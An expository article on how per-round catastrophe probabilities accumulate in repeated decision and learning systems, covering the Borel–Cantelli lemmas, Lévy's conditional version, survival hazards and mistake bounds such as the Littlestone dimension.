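# When repeated risks add up to finitely many catastrophes: summable and non-summable failure probabilities in learning systems

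## Per-round risk, expected totals and the two Borel–Cantelli lemmas

A system that makes repeated decisions, such as a program that sets drug doses or steers a vehicle, may risk disaster each time. Even if each decision is very safe, the whole run can be dangerous because the risks add up. Probability theory has dealt with this accumulation since the early twentieth century, mainly through two results named after Émile Borel and Francesco Paolo Cantelli. Both depend on whether the failure probabilities have a finite sum over an infinite run.

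A round is one decision of the system, numbered t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A catastrophe is a failure that causes irreversible harm. The per-round probability p_t is the probability of a catastrophe in round t, as assessed before the run begins. N is the number of catastrophes over the unlimited run, and N_T is the number in the first T rounds.

Although no real system runs forever, the unlimited run is a useful idealisation because N_T can never exceed N. A finite expected total therefore bounds the expected count for every run length, even if we don't know in advance when the system will be retired.

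### Why the expected total equals the sum of the risks

Let I_t equal 1 if round t brings a catastrophe and 0 if it does not. The total N is then I_1 + I_2 + I_3 + …, and the average value of each term is 1 × p_t + 0 × (1 − p_t), which is just p_t. The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations (the property that mathematicians call linearity), so E[N_T] = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_T. Going from T rounds to infinitely many takes one more step. Because no I_t is ever negative, Tonelli's theorem permits the exchange of expectation and infinite sum, and this is how Sigman (2009), in *Borel-Cantelli Lemmas*, arrives at the formula

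E[N] = p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + …

Nothing in this derivation requires the rounds to be independent. Take two rounds with a probability of 0.1 each. If they are independent, the chance of exactly one catastrophe is 0.18 and the chance of two is 0.01, for an expected 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.2. If the two rounds always fail together, the chance of two catastrophes is 0.1 and the expected number is again 0.2. If a failure in one round rules out a failure in the other, there is a 0.2 chance of exactly one, and the answer has still not moved. Dependence changes how catastrophes bunch together and leaves their average number alone. (A catastrophe that ends the run is an extreme case of dependence, since N can then never exceed 1.)

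So the expected total is finite exactly when the sum of the p_t is finite. A sequence of probabilities with a finite sum is called summable.

### How fast the risk has to fall

The simplest case is a constant risk. If p_t = 0.001 in every round, the expected number of catastrophes is 1,000 after a million rounds and a billion after a trillion. With a smaller positive constant, the expected total grows more slowly but still without bound. People are used to treating very small probabilities as zero, and Borel proposed thresholds for doing so. *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2006) reports that he considered a probability of 10⁻⁶ negligible on the human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on the terrestrial scale and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the cosmic scale. These thresholds may work for an event that has one chance to happen. But a system that fails with probability 10⁻⁶ in every round has a million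 expected catastrophes in a trillion rounds, and even a constant risk of 10⁻⁵⁰ per round sums to infinity over endless rounds.

Durham University's lecture notes *Sequences of events and their limits* work through the well-known example of a monkey at a typewriter. The monkey hits 50 keys at random, so the chance that a given block of six letters reads "banana" is 1 in 50⁶, or about 1 in 15.6 billion. The probability that the word has not yet appeared is above 99.99% after a million blocks, about 53% after ten billion, and 0.17% after a hundred billion. If "banana" stands for the catastrophe, a system with a constant risk this small would look perfectly safe for a very long time before the catastrophe became likely.

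A risk that falls to zero is better, but it may fall too slowly to keep the expected total finite. The standard example is p_t = 1/t. The terms after 1/2 can be grouped into blocks that each add up to more than 1/2: 1/3 + 1/4, then the four terms from 1/5 to 1/8, then the next eight, and so on. The sum therefore grows without limit, and each doubling of the run adds about 0.69 expected catastrophes. According to Underground Mathematics, a teaching resource from the University of Cambridge, the sum of the first n terms lies between ln n and 1 + ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. It is about 14.4 after a million rounds and about 28 after a trillion. The growth is so slow that, according to MathWorld, the sum takes 12,367 terms to reach 10 and about 1.5 × 10⁴³ to reach 100.

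If p_t = 1/t², however, the risks over all rounds sum to π²/6, or about 1.645, so the expected number of catastrophes never exceeds that, no matter how many rounds there are. More generally, 1/t^a is summable if and only if a is greater than 1. Any geometric decline, such as halving the risk each round, is also summable.

The following table compares several rates, with entries calculated from the formulas. The rate 1/(t ln t) starts at round 2 and 1/(t ln² t) at round 3, because the formulas do not give valid probabilities in earlier rounds.

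| Risk in round t | Expected catastrophes in a million rounds | In a trillion rounds | Over an unlimited run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 | infinite |
| 1/√t | about 1,999 | about 2,000,000 | infinite |
| 1/t | 14.4 | 28.2 | infinite |
| 1/(t ln t) | 3.4 | 4.1 | infinite |
| 1/(t ln² t) | 0.997 | 1.033 | 1.069 |
| 1/t² | 1.645 | 1.645 | 1.645 |

In the second row, the rate 1/√t produces about twice as many expected catastrophes over a million rounds as the constant rate 0.001, even though 1/√t goes to zero, because it stays at or above 0.001 throughout those rounds. The constant rate has the larger expected total only after about four million rounds.

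Comparing sums with areas under curves shows that the row for 1/(t ln t) has an infinite total and the row for 1/(t ln² t) has a finite one. For a steadily declining rate, the sum of all terms after round T is at most the area under the curve from T onward and at least the area from T + 1 onward. The area under 1/(x ln x) from 2 to T is ln ln T − ln ln 2, which grows without limit. The area under 1/(x ln² x) from T onward is 1/ln T, which is finite. The Durham notes state the general rule that probabilities of the form 1/(t (ln t)^β) have a finite sum when β is greater than 1 and an infinite sum when β is 1 or less.

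The sum of 1/(t ln² t) is finite but converges very slowly. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *Decimal expansion of Sum_{n>=2} 1/(n log(n)^2)* gives 2.1097 for the sum from round 2 onward. The term for round 2 is about 1.041, which cannot be a probability, and leaving it out gives the 1.069 in the table. The remainder after T rounds is about 1/ln T, which is 0.072 after a million rounds and 0.036 after a trillion, so a run a million times longer only halves the remainder. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 2.7 × 10⁴³ rounds. For 1/t², the remainder is about 1/T, so it falls to 0.01 after about a hundred rounds.

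Inserting further logarithms of logarithms produces pairs of series that lie even closer to the border between convergence and divergence. OEIS's *Decimal expansion of Sum_{k>=3} 1/(k log k (log log k)^2)* describes a convergent series that needs 10 to the power 3.14 × 10⁸⁶ terms before its sum is accurate to two decimals. The same entry includes a similar series without the square, which diverges, but whose partial sums pass 10 only after a googolplex of terms (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). No physical run could distinguish the two kinds of series, so a designer needs an argument about how the system works to know which kind it follows.

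A finite expected total is not necessarily small. Multiplying every p_t by the same positive constant multiplies the total by that constant but cannot change whether it is finite. With p_t = 0.001/t, the expected total is infinite, but the first trillion rounds contribute only 0.028 expected catastrophes. Conversely, a system that fails with probability 0.001 in each of its first billion rounds and with probability zero afterwards has a summable risk but a million expected catastrophes. Summability depends only on the probabilities in distant rounds, so it matters for long or open-ended deployments. For a system with a short planned life, the sum over that life is more informative.

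### The first lemma: a finite sum means finitely many catastrophes

An expected total is an average over all possible runs, while the first Borel–Cantelli lemma concerns individual runs: if the p_t are summable, then almost surely (with probability 1) only finitely many catastrophes happen. The rounds need not be independent. The lemma has two short proofs, each of which gives a result that the other does not.

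The first proof uses E[N]. Let q be the probability that N is infinite. For any number k, N is at least k with probability at least q, so E[N] is at least kq. If q were positive, E[N] would have to be infinite, since k can be as large as one likes. But E[N] is the sum of the p_t, which is finite by assumption, so q must be zero. The same reasoning shows that the probability of k or more catastrophes is at most E[N]/k. For p_t = 1/t², the chance of 17 or more catastrophes over an unlimited run is therefore below 10%, whatever the dependence between rounds.

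The second proof looks at what remains of the sum after round n:

r_n = p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + p_{n+3} + …

The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. This is Boole's inequality, and the reason is simply that the sum counts any overlap between the events more than once. Applied to all rounds after n, it shows that

P(any catastrophe after round n) ≤ r_n.

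By the tail bound, the probability of at least one catastrophe after round n is at most r_n, the sum of the catastrophe probabilities for all later rounds. A run with infinitely many catastrophes has at least one after round n, for every n, so the probability of such a run is at most r_n for every n. When the sum over all rounds is finite, r_n shrinks to zero as n grows, so this probability must be zero.

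The tail bound is probably the more useful result for anyone running a system, because it limits the chance of any further catastrophe after a given round. Someone who accepts a chance of 0.001 needs to find the round n after which the remaining sum, r_n, is at most 0.001. With p_t = 1/t², that is round 1,000. With p_t = 1/(t ln² t), it is around round 10⁴³⁴. Both sequences are summable, so the lemma applies to both, but only the first gives a guarantee that would be useful in practice. When the sum is infinite, r_n is infinite for every n, and the bound gives no information.

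Boole's inequality bounds the chance of a catastrophe after round n by the sum of the later p_t. For independent rounds with p_t = 1/t², this bound is close to the exact chance. The probability of no catastrophe after round n is the product of the factors 1 − 1/t² over all t > n. Since 1 − 1/t² = (t − 1)(t + 1)/t², almost everything cancels, leaving n/(n + 1). The exact chance of a later catastrophe is therefore 1/(n + 1), while the bound is at most 1/n. The bound becomes loose when failures cluster, because the sum counts a run once for each failure in it.

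### The second lemma: independent rounds and an infinite sum

The second lemma applies when the rounds are independent and the p_t sum to infinity. Infinitely many catastrophes then happen almost surely.

For the proof, fix a round n and ask how likely it is that the rounds from n + 1 to m all pass without a catastrophe. Independence allows one to multiply:

P(no catastrophe in rounds n + 1 to m) = (1 − p_{n+1})(1 − p_{n+2}) … (1 − p_m).

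The inequality 1 − x ≤ exp(−x) applies to each factor. (The line 1 − x touches the curve exp(−x) at x = 0 and lies below it everywhere else.) Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the product is at most

exp(−(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + … + p_m)).

A divergent sum of risks still diverges without its first n terms, so the exponent goes to minus infinity as m grows and the bound goes to zero. The probability that no catastrophe follows round n is therefore zero for every n. Because there are only countably many rounds, the probability that catastrophes stop after some round is also zero. So almost surely a catastrophe follows every round, which means there are infinitely many.

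The exponential bound also applies to finite stretches of rounds. If the rounds are independent and the expected number of catastrophes is 3, the chance of having none is at most exp(−3), or about 5%, however the risk is spread over the stretch.

The monkey example shows that the second lemma is hardly necessary when the risk is constant. According to the Durham notes, the lemma is most useful for probabilities that go to zero slowly enough to leave the sum infinite. The rate 1/t is again the simplest example. The factors 1 − 1/t = (t − 1)/t cancel in sequence, so the chance of no catastrophe from round n + 1 through round m is exactly n/m. A system that has just completed round 1,000 has one chance in a thousand of reaching the end of round 1,000,000 without another catastrophe. At the end of round 1,000,000, its chance of reaching the end of round 1,000,000,000 without another is again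 one in a thousand, even though the risk in each round is by then tiny. Sigman adds that under this rate the rounds without failure also go on forever. These make up nearly all of the run, since the expected share of catastrophes in the first million rounds is 14.4 in a million. That share keeps falling, so an observer who tracked only the failure rate would see steady improvement.

For independent rounds, the two lemmas together imply that the probability of infinitely many catastrophes is 0 if the per-round probabilities have a finite sum and 1 if the sum is infinite. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Borel-Cantelli lemma* calls this Borel's zero-or-one criterion. The first lemma holds even without independence. The proof of the second needs independence to multiply probabilities across rounds, and without it an infinite expected total does not guarantee infinitely many catastrophes.

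### Where the lemmas come from

Borel published the zero-or-one result in 1909, in a paper on what he called denumerable probabilities. As Barone and Novikoff (1978) describe in *A History of the Axiomatic Formulation of Probability from Borel to Kolmogorov*, he considered an infinite sequence of independent trials, each a success or a failure, with a success probability that may differ from trial to trial. He looked for the probability of exactly k successes and the probability of infinitely many. The second question was new. His conclusions were right, but Barone and Novikoff find many gaps in his arguments and repeat Mark Kac's remark that nearly all of the paper's proofs are false while its theorems are true.

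Borel assumed independence throughout, even in the convergent case, where it is not needed. This is odd, because he had come close to the general result in 1903, in a geometric form. He showed that if infinitely many regions of space have volumes with a finite sum, then regions of arbitrarily small total volume can cover all the points that lie in infinitely many of them. Barone and Novikoff suggest that he did not see probability as similar enough to volume for the same argument to apply.

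The version for arbitrary events goes back to Cantelli's work of 1916 and 1917. Regazzini (2005), in *Probability and statistics in Italy during the First World War*, traces it to his use of Boole's inequality for infinite sequences of events. Cantelli was working as an actuary at the time and also applied the inequality to an insurer's risk of ruin. A company starts with capital G and stays solvent as long as its accumulated losses do not exceed G at the end of any year. The year-end totals are heavily dependent, since each includes all the earlier losses. Boole's inequality still shows that the chance of staying solvent through all n years is at least 1 minus the sum, over those years, of the probability that accumulated losses exceed G at the end of the year.

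## Finite expectation, eventual safety and survival are different claims

Cantelli's insurer could go bankrupt only once, so his calculation concerned the chance that it never would. For a system that can fail and carry on, one may care more about the average number of failures, or about whether they ever stop. Four claims about an unlimited run are easy to confuse:

- Finite expectation: E[N], the average number of catastrophes, is finite.
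- Eventual safety: N is finite almost surely, so catastrophes stop at some point in practically every run.
- Positive survival: the survival probability P(N = 0), the chance that no catastrophe ever happens, is above zero.
- A 1 − δ guarantee: P(N = 0) is at least 1 − δ, for some small δ that the designer has chosen.

Finite expectation implies eventual safety, by the first Borel–Cantelli lemma. A 1 − δ guarantee implies a positive probability of survival, and the guarantee itself follows if E[N] ≤ δ, because the probability of any catastrophe is at most E[N]. Few other implications hold in general. For example, a system that is certain to fail in round 1 and perfectly safe afterwards has E[N] = 1 but no chance of survival.

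In safe reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error under a limit on harm. Researchers have to choose whether that limit applies to expected harm or to the probability of staying safe. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a cap on expected cumulative cost with a requirement to stay in a safe set with a given probability. With a suitable cost function, meeting the cap guarantees that the requirement is met, but the two are not equivalent.

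A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows the difference between limiting expected damage and limiting damage with probability 1. Each move left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and moving right ends the episode. If expected damage may not exceed c, the best policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) each time. With c = 5, a sixth of episodes have no damage, while about 2.6% have 20 units or more. If damage may not exceed 5 with probability 1, the best policy goes left exactly five times in every episode. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a probability-one limit as the stricter notion of safety. Such a limit is also stricter than eventual safety, which allows a different finite number of catastrophes in each run, without a common ceiling.

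### One shared draw: eventual safety with an infinite expectation

Suppose a single number U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 before the run starts, and the system fails in every round t where U is below 1/t. U could be the unmeasured strength of a part, and 1/t a load that the operators reduce every round. The notes for Durham University's *Probability II* include this as an exercise to show that the second Borel–Cantelli lemma need not hold without independence.

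The probability of failure in round t is 1/t, so E[N] is infinite, yet N is finite in every run. Failures occur in exactly the rounds where t is below 1/U. If U = 0.3, for example, the system fails in rounds 1, 2 and 3, and from round 4 onward the load is too small to break the part. The chance that N is at least k is the chance that U is below 1/k, which is 1/k.

Half of all runs have just one catastrophe. The average is infinite because of rare runs with enormous numbers of them. Over a million rounds the expected number is 14.4, and about 7.9 of that comes from the one run in a thousand that has 1,000 catastrophes or more. (Round 1 always fails here. Replacing 1/t with 1/(t + 1) raises the survival probability to one half and leaves the expectation infinite.)

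Eventual safety also doesn't specify a round by which catastrophes will have stopped. The last catastrophe happens in round N, so the chance that it happens in round k or later is again 1/k, and the average round in which it happens is infinite too.

With independent rounds this could not happen, by Borel's zero-or-one criterion. Independence also makes large totals far less likely. Estrada and Högele (2022), in *Moment estimates in the first Borel-Cantelli Lemma*, prove that if the rounds are independent and E[N] = C, the chance of k or more catastrophes is at most

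exp(−C) × (eC/k)^k

for any k above C. Take the rate 1/t², for which C is about 1.645. The chance of 17 or more catastrophes is then below 3 in a hundred billion. If instead a single draw governs all the rounds, with failure whenever U is below 1/t², the chance is 1/17², or about 0.35%. Both systems have the same per-round probabilities and the same finite expectation.

### Lévy's conditional version

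Independence is a poor assumption for a learning system, since what it does in one round depends on what happened in earlier ones. Paul Lévy found a way around it in 1937. Let h_t be the conditional probability of a catastrophe in round t, given everything that happened before that round. Whereas p_t is a fixed number, h_t depends on the history, and p_t is its average over all possible histories. Stepanov (2013), in *On the Use of the Borel-Cantelli Lemma in Markov Chains*, states Lévy's result as follows: with probability 1, infinitely many catastrophes happen if and only if

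h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + … = ∞.

This sum may be finite in some runs and infinite in others. When the rounds are independent, h_t equals p_t, and the two Borel–Cantelli lemmas follow.

The proof compares the number of catastrophes with the sum of the conditional probabilities. Define

D_T = N_T − (h_1 + … + h_T).

In each round, D goes up by 1 − h_t if there is a catastrophe and down by h_t if there is none. Given the past, the average change is zero, so D is a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. No change is larger than 1, and a martingale with bounded changes almost surely either settles at a finite value or swings without limit in both directions, so it has probability zero of drifting to plus or minus infinity. If the number of catastrophes were infinite and the sum of the h_t finite, D would drift to plus infinity, and in the opposite case to minus infinity. So almost surely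 both are finite or both are infinite. *Generalized Borel-Cantelli lemma*, in the mathlib library of formal proofs, gives a machine-checked version of this argument.

For the shared draw, suppose the system has failed in every round up to t − 1. Then U must be below 1/(t − 1), and the chance that it is also below 1/t is (t − 1)/t. The conditional risk therefore rises towards 1 as long as the failures continue. After the first round without a failure, U is known to be too large for any later load, so the conditional risk is zero from then on. A run with N catastrophes has N + 1 rounds with positive conditional risk, so its conditional risks have a finite sum, as Lévy's result requires. Averaging the conditional risk in round t over all runs gives p_t = 1/t. Since these probabilities add up to infinity, the average of the sums is infinite even though each run's sum is finite.

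If a designer can prove that h_1 + h_2 + … is at most some fixed number B in every run, then E[N] ≤ B, because E[N] is the average of that sum over runs. A proof that the sum is finite in every run, without a common bound, guarantees eventual safety but not finite expectation.

Freedman (1973), in *Another Note on the Borel-Cantelli Lemma and the Strong Law*, showed that the chance of the count N being high while the sum is low, or the reverse, is exponentially small. He also showed that if each conditional probability is small and their sum is nearly the same number a in every run, then N approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean a. The chance of no catastrophe is then about exp(−a), so a = 0.1 gives a survival probability of about 90%.

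Stepanov considers sequences in which the chance of failure depends only on whether the previous round failed, and in which p_t tends to zero. In such sequences, infinitely many failures happen almost surely if the probabilities of failing right after a safe round have an infinite sum, and only finitely many if that sum is finite. We can therefore ignore failures that directly follow other failures, which simplifies the analysis of systems that fail in long unbroken spells. In the shared-draw example, a failure never follows a safe round, so the sum is zero.

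### A permanently faulty system: a 1 − δ guarantee with an infinite expectation

Now suppose that a system is sound with probability 1 − δ and never fails, and that otherwise it has a permanent fault and fails with probability c in every round. The 1 − δ guarantee holds over an unlimited run. But the probability of a catastrophe in any given round is δc, which never falls, so

E[N_T] = δcT.

With δ = 0.01 and c = 0.001, 99% of such systems never fail, but the expected number of catastrophes is 10 after a million rounds and 10,000 after a billion. Eventual safety also fails, because N is infinite with probability δ. Setting c = 1 gives the simplest counterexample in the Durham University notes, in which one event happens either in every round or in none.

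Lévy's sum is finite for a sound system and infinite for a faulty one. In a sound system, each round without a catastrophe makes a fault less likely, and the conditional risks sum to less than δ/(1 − δ), or about 0.0101 with these numbers. In a faulty system, the first catastrophe reveals the fault, and the conditional risk is c in every later round. If the operators can recognise that first catastrophe and shut the system down, N is at most 1 and E[N] drops from infinity to δ. The guarantee is therefore much more useful when somebody can act on a failure. If nobody can, a designer who knows the number of rounds T can choose δ no larger than 1/T, which keeps E[N_T] at or below 1.

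High-probability guarantees of this kind are standard in learning theory. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in which a learner must come close to the best policy with probability at least 1 − δ. A stronger form, uniform-PAC, requires that, with the same probability, the learner stay within a limit on its number of bad episodes for every standard of "bad" at once. This guarantee doesn't limit the number of bad episodes in the remaining runs, which have probability at most δ. It also doesn't limit how late bad episodes can occur in the other runs. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a uniform-PAC learner may still use a very bad policy in some very late round.

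The same distinction appears in results about regret, a learner's accumulated shortfall against a comparison policy. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, who introduced uniform-PAC in *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017), observe that expected regret is an average and high-probability regret is a quantile. If the worst 1% of runs get worse, the average rises but the 99% quantile stays the same. The faulty systems dominate E[N_T] because it is also an average.

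### Terminal catastrophes: multiplying the chances of survival

If the first catastrophe ends the run, N is 0 or 1, so finite expectation and eventual safety hold automatically, even for a very dangerous system. A finite sum of the per-round probabilities p_t doesn't show that the system is safe either. If the system has a constant 0.001 chance of destruction in each round it reaches, the p_t sum to exactly 1, because the system is less and less likely to reach later rounds.

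What matters is the hazard, the probability h_t of a catastrophe in round t given that none has happened before. To survive T rounds the system must get through each of them in turn, so

P(no catastrophe in T rounds) = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_T).

If no single h_t equals 1, this product has a positive limit if and only if the hazards are summable. When their sum is infinite, the product tends to zero because 1 − x ≤ exp(−x), as in the proof of the second lemma. When their sum is finite, the hazards after some time add up to less than 1/2. The product of the factors after that time is at least 1 minus the sum of those hazards, so it is more than 1/2, and multiplying by the finitely many earlier factors, which are all positive, cannot make it zero. This equivalence needs no independence assumption, because each hazard is already conditional on survival so far. *Weak independence of events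 and the converse of the Borel–Cantelli Lemma* (2020) relies on the same equivalence.

Two hazards allow exact calculation, because the factors cancel as they did for independent rounds. If h_t = 1/(t + 1)², the chance of surviving T rounds is

(T + 2) / (2(T + 1)),

which falls from 3/4 after one round towards 1/2. Such a system has an even chance of lasting for ever. If h_t = 1/(t + 1), the chance is 1/(T + 1), which tends to zero. A system in its millionth round faces a hazard of only about one in a million, but just one in a million such systems gets that far. Oddly, the average lifetime is infinite, since adding up the survival probabilities gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. Destruction is certain, and its expected date is infinitely far away.

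*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) objects to assigning probability zero to something that could happen, and uses the same hazards, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, as an example. It proposes that the probability of surviving them all is infinitesimal, meaning above zero but smaller than every positive real number. This allows finer comparisons between cases where the standard probability of survival is zero. The chance of survival in those cases is still at most infinitesimal, whereas with hazards of 1/(t + 1)² it is 50%.

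Statisticians who study lifetimes use the term "cure fraction" for a positive chance of never failing. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) explains that a cure fraction exists when the accumulated hazard stays finite, so a constant hazard leaves none. *Survival Strategies* (2008) calculates long-term survival when the annual risk is multiplied by roughly a fixed factor b each year. If b = 0.6, facing the risk for ever is equivalent to facing the initial risk for 2.5 years. If the chance of surviving a year starts at 90%, the chance of surviving indefinitely is then about 77%.

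Redundancy can lower the hazard. In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) consider an entity that replaces lost copies from the survivors and dies only if all its copies perish in the same period, each independently with probability μ. With N(t) copies, the hazard is μ raised to the power N(t). They show that the entity can have a positive chance of surviving forever if the number of copies grows logarithmically with time. For μ = 0.1, keeping log₁₀ t copies gives a hazard of 1/t and no chance of surviving forever, while keeping twice as many gives a hazard of 1/t² and a positive chance, provided the count starts at one or more. After a million periods, the entity would have 6 copies in the first case and 12 in the second.

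This calculation depends on the copies failing independently. Sandberg and Armstrong expect risks that strike all copies at once to dominate in reality. If such a common risk never falls towards zero, indefinite survival is impossible however many copies there are.

There is some evidence about the hazards of actual AI systems, though it concerns failed tasks rather than catastrophes. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) reanalysed results from the research organisation METR on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. He found that a constant hazard per minute of task length, measured by how long a human takes, fitted the agents' results about as well as METR's two-parameter curve. Under a constant hazard, the longest task that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as the longest it completes half the time, and the longest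 it completes 99% of the time should be about a seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that study, the 80% length was 15 minutes and the 50% length was 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter.

Humans did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. Ord suggests that they may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that people of different ability may each have their own constant hazard. In the second case, the weaker ones fail early and the hazard of the remaining group falls, although nobody has improved. Similarly, the permanently faulty system's conditional risk falls after each quiet round only because a fault is less likely to be present. Ord presents the constant hazard as a rough fit on one set of tasks, and whether it holds elsewhere is unknown.

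The table sets the examples side by side.

| System | E[N] | Chance that N is finite | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails when a shared U is below 1/t | infinite | 1 | 0 |
| Fails when a shared U is below 1/(t + 1) | infinite | 1 | 1/2 |
| Faulty with probability δ, then fails at rate c | infinite | 1 − δ | 1 − δ |
| Terminal, hazard 1/(t + 1)² | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Terminal, hazard 1/(t + 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

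### Does convergence matter if every deployment ends?

One can object that all of this concerns infinite runs, and no real system runs forever. Over a fixed number of rounds every sum is finite, so whether the series would converge seems irrelevant.

The objection has merit. Suppose one system has a constant risk of 10⁻⁹ per round and another has a risk of min(1, 100/t²) in round t, so that it is certain to fail in each of the first ten rounds. Over a million rounds, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.001 under the constant risk, which is not summable, and about 19.5 under the other, which is. The expected total under the constant risk does not reach 19.5 until about 19.5 billion rounds have passed. Anyone who is sure that the system will be retired after a million rounds should therefore prefer the constant risk, and a proof of safety up to a chosen end date is useful in such cases.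 *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) gives conditions for such a proof.

But operators often don't know the end date, and they tend to extend the life of a system that works. Suppose both systems have completed a million rounds and are up for renewal. Another million rounds would add 0.001 expected catastrophes under the constant risk and only 0.00005 under the declining one. A thousand such renewals would add one expected catastrophe under the constant risk, but no number of renewals would add more than 0.0001 under the declining one.

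Because N_T never exceeds N, a finite E[N] limits the expected count even if the operators use the system's record to decide when to stop. This assumes that extending the run doesn't change the risk in each round. If the risks are not summable, there is no such limit, and the operators have to redo the calculation each time they extend the run.

Many formulations of safe reinforcement learning discount future costs, multiplying the cost in each later round by a further factor γ below 1. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* notes that this amounts to letting the run end at random, with the same probability in every round. With γ = 0.99, the average run lasts 100 rounds, and a constant risk of 0.001 has a discounted total of 0.1. Even a system that fails in every round has a discounted total of 100. Because discounted totals are finite for every sequence of risks,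 a bound on a discounted total cannot establish that the undiscounted risks are summable.

Since a finite sum can still be large, someone planning a million rounds that might be extended would want few expected catastrophes both during those rounds and after them. A constant risk of 10⁻⁹ per round meets only the first requirement, and a risk of min(1, 100/t²) in round t meets only the second. A risk of 0.001/t² meets both, with about 0.0016 expected catastrophes over an unlimited run.

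## Which prediction problems allow only finitely many mistakes

In a learning system the risk falls as the system learns, so the sum of the risks depends on how fast the system can learn. A designer cannot simply set the risk in round t to 0.001/t². The easiest case to analyse is prediction with full feedback. In each round the learner sees an input, predicts whether its label is 0 or 1, and then sees the true label, whatever it predicted. The true labels follow a fixed rule, which is in the class of hypotheses the learner starts with. Suppose every wrong prediction is a survivable catastrophe, so that N is the total number of mistakes.

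The learner sees the labels whatever it predicts, so it never has to take a risk to get information. Whether N can be finite then depends only on the hypothesis class and how the inputs arise.

### Voting among finitely many hypotheses

If the class is finite, the learner can keep a list of the hypotheses that agree with every label so far and predict by majority vote. This is the halving algorithm. When the vote is wrong, at least half of the list voted for the wrong label, and the learner strikes those hypotheses out. The true hypothesis always stays on the list. So if the class has H hypotheses, at least one remains after M mistakes, and at most H/2^M do. It follows that

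N ≤ log₂ H.

With a million hypotheses, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however long it runs. This limit holds in every run, for any inputs in any order, so E[N] is also at most 19 under every distribution of inputs.

A learner that follows the first surviving hypothesis on its list, instead of taking a vote, may eliminate only one hypothesis with each mistake, so it could make 999,999 mistakes.

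### Littlestone dimension

The number of hypotheses can be a poor measure of difficulty. Suppose that exactly one of a trillion codes opens a lock, and the learner has to predict whether each code it sees will work. The halving bound is 39 mistakes. But a learner that predicts failure for every code until one works makes at most one mistake, even if there are infinitely many codes.

In 1988 Nick Littlestone found the quantity that gives the exact number of mistakes. It is based on a branching series of questions, in which the first question is an input, its two possible labels lead to two further inputs, and so on for d levels. This is a Littlestone tree of depth d if each of its 2^d paths agrees with some hypothesis in the class. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree, or infinity if there are trees of every depth. In the lock problem it is 1, since a label of 1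 on the first question identifies the code and leaves only one possible answer to any second question.

No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than d mistakes when the dimension is d. An opponent can walk down the tree, present the input at each level, and declare every prediction wrong. Some hypothesis agrees with the resulting labels, so they are allowed. Lu (2023) points out in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* that the bound still holds if the opponent must fix the true hypothesis in advance, because anyone who knows the learner's algorithm can simulate the game beforehand and choose the hypothesis accordingly. A randomised learner can do somewhat better, but it still makes d/2 mistakes on average if coin tosses decide the labels on the way down.

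Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm achieves the limit of d mistakes. For each of the two possible labels, the learner computes the Littlestone dimension of the hypotheses that would survive, then predicts the label whose group has the larger dimension. Every mistake lowers the dimension of the surviving hypotheses by at least one. If their dimension is k before the prediction, the two groups cannot both have dimension k, because placing the current input above a tree of depth k from each group would make a tree of depth k + 1. A mistake leaves the group the learner did not predict, so the dimension falls below k. Since the dimension starts at d, there can be at most d mistakes.

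A class can have a small dimension even if it has uncountably many members. Let the inputs be points in three-dimensional space, with label 1 for points on an unknown plane through the origin. The learner predicts 1 only for points that must lie on the plane given the points already known to lie on it. The first mistake reveals a line in the plane and the second reveals the whole plane, so the learner makes at most two mistakes. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) uses the same argument for a much wider family of curved surfaces.

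### Infinite classes without a common bound

Suppose the inputs are the natural numbers, and the label is 1 for every number from some unknown threshold n upward. An opponent who repeatedly bisects the range from 1 to 2^d can force the learner to make d mistakes. This works for every d, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite and no single bound on the number of mistakes holds for all thresholds.

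Some learners still make only finitely many mistakes. One predicts 1 for every number above the largest known 0. Each mistake reveals a new number below the threshold n, so for any sequence of inputs it makes at most n − 1 mistakes, or 19 if the threshold is 20.

Another learner predicts 0 until its first mistake. If that mistake comes at the number x, only x thresholds remain possible, and the halving algorithm then makes at most log₂ x more mistakes. This limit depends on the inputs as well as the threshold. A first mistake at x = 1,000,000 allows up to 19 more, even if the threshold is 20. The learner makes no mistakes if an opponent presents 1, 2, 3 and so on forever and labels each one 0, whereas the learner that predicts 1 above the largest known 0 is wrong in every round. Every finite stretch of those labels agrees with some threshold, but no threshold agrees with the whole sequence.

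Bousquet and colleagues show that a learner can guarantee finitely many mistakes, even against an opponent who need not choose a target function in advance, exactly when the class has no infinite Littlestone tree. Such a tree continues forever along every path, and the opponent can use it to force a mistake in every round. Thresholds on the natural numbers have trees of every finite depth but no infinite tree, because label 1 at the first input x leaves only x possible thresholds, too few to continue the tree forever.

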